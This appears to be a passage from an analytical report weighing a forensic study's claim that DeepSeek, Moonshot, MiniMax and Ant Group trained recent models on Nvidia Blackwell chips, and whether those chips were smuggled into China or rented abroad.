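DePue described the results more boldly on social media than in the study. A post quoted in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four labs built their newest models on Blackwell chips. According to the study, the pattern identifies the hardware that created the starting weights and "supports, without proving" that the same kind of hardware was used for training. According to Owen, TechCrunch went further than the study and reported that the labs had trained the models on restricted chips.

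Creating the starting weights takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training does. In the usual 16-bit format, K3's parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, which would fit in a single NVL72 rack. In principle, a lab could have rented one rack for an hour, saved the starting weights and trained the model on other hardware.

A developer could create a model's starting weights on different chips from the ones used for training, but this is unlikely. Training software normally has the training chips create the weights when the run begins, so that each chip already holds its own part of the model. Creating them elsewhere would take extra effort and gain nothing. The 24 checks also support this conclusion, because in each case the starting weights were created on a kind of chip that the developer said it had used.

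A lab that did switch would also have needed thousands of other chips. These could have been Chinese, but the best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference and only rarely for pretraining large models. Tom's Hardware cited reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, then returned to Nvidia's. Hopper chips are a more realistic alternative, and some of the labs may have used both Hopper and Blackwell.

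Other researchers can check much of this because the weights are public. DePue has also published scripts and selected rows from five models, including DeepSeek-V3. Jones (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* that publishing the code is not the same as independent replication. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings by 16 November. No full replication, detailed technical critique or reply from the four labs appears to have come out since.

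The method may stop working now that developers know about it. A lab can avoid detection by generating the starting weights on an ordinary processor or overwriting the unused rows before release. If DeepSeek tried to remove traces of American chips from V4, as the US official expected in February, it missed the ones this method detects.

### Smuggled or rented?

The study gives no direct evidence of where the chips were, how the labs obtained them or whether anyone broke the law. But the type of Blackwell chip a lab used offers a hint, because smugglers reportedly prefer the eight-GPU servers that hold B200s and B300s. The racks that hold most GB200s and GB300s are harder to smuggle but easier to find abroad, as Megaspeed's imports show.

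#### DeepSeek

The evidence for training on smuggled chips is strongest for DeepSeek. The Information's six sources and the US official all said its chips were in China, and V4-Flash matches the kind of server that smugglers prefer. The best estimates for V4-Flash and V4-Pro add up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips if the runs took place at the same time, which is consistent with the "several thousand" that The Information reported four months before the models came out.

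The smuggling account fits V4-Pro less well, because training it on GB200s or GB300s would have taken about 28 to 35 racks. The rack in Shanghai suggests that smugglers can move them, but nobody has publicly documented dozens in one place in China. DeepSeek may have trained V4-Flash on smuggled servers and V4-Pro on rented racks abroad. It may also have had both the servers and the racks in Inner Mongolia, or neither.

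DeepSeek probably trained V4 partly on smuggled Blackwell chips. A court would want much better evidence, such as a serial number, a delivery record or a named witness.

#### Moonshot

Moonshot more likely trained Kimi K3 on rented chips than on smuggled ones. Kratsios said Moonshot's chips were in Thailand, and The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3. Moonshot also expects the new remote-access rule to delay its next model by at least six months, which would be odd if it had trained K3 mainly on smuggled chips in China.

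The hardware supports the same conclusion. K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, and would have needed 28 to 42 racks, or 63 if Antipov's figure is right. The article on the Chinese financial news site assumed in July that Moonshot had thousands of Hopper-equivalents but couldn't deploy GB200 racks at large scale. That may well have been true of its computing power inside China.

Still, the US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems as well as renting them. Some of the purchased systems may have reached China and been used for experiments, reinforcement learning or other work supporting the main training run. The part of Kimi K2.7-Code that matches a B200 or B300 shows Moonshot also had access to some servers with eight GPUs each.

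#### MiniMax and Ant Group

Much less is known about the other two companies. The chip types suggest that MiniMax-M3 was trained on eight-GPU servers and Ling-3.1-flash on racks, but there appear to be no public reports of where either company's Blackwells were. MiniMax's run, the smallest of the five, needed 500 to 600 chips, or 63 to 75 servers. A single large black-market order could have supplied that many. A foreign cloud company could have supplied them just as easily, and until November 2026 that would probably have been legal.

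The new rule may give the US government a better idea. The best estimates for both runs are above the rule's threshold of about 333 B200s, so if MiniMax and Ant Group still rent that many chips abroad, the operators will have to apply for licences.
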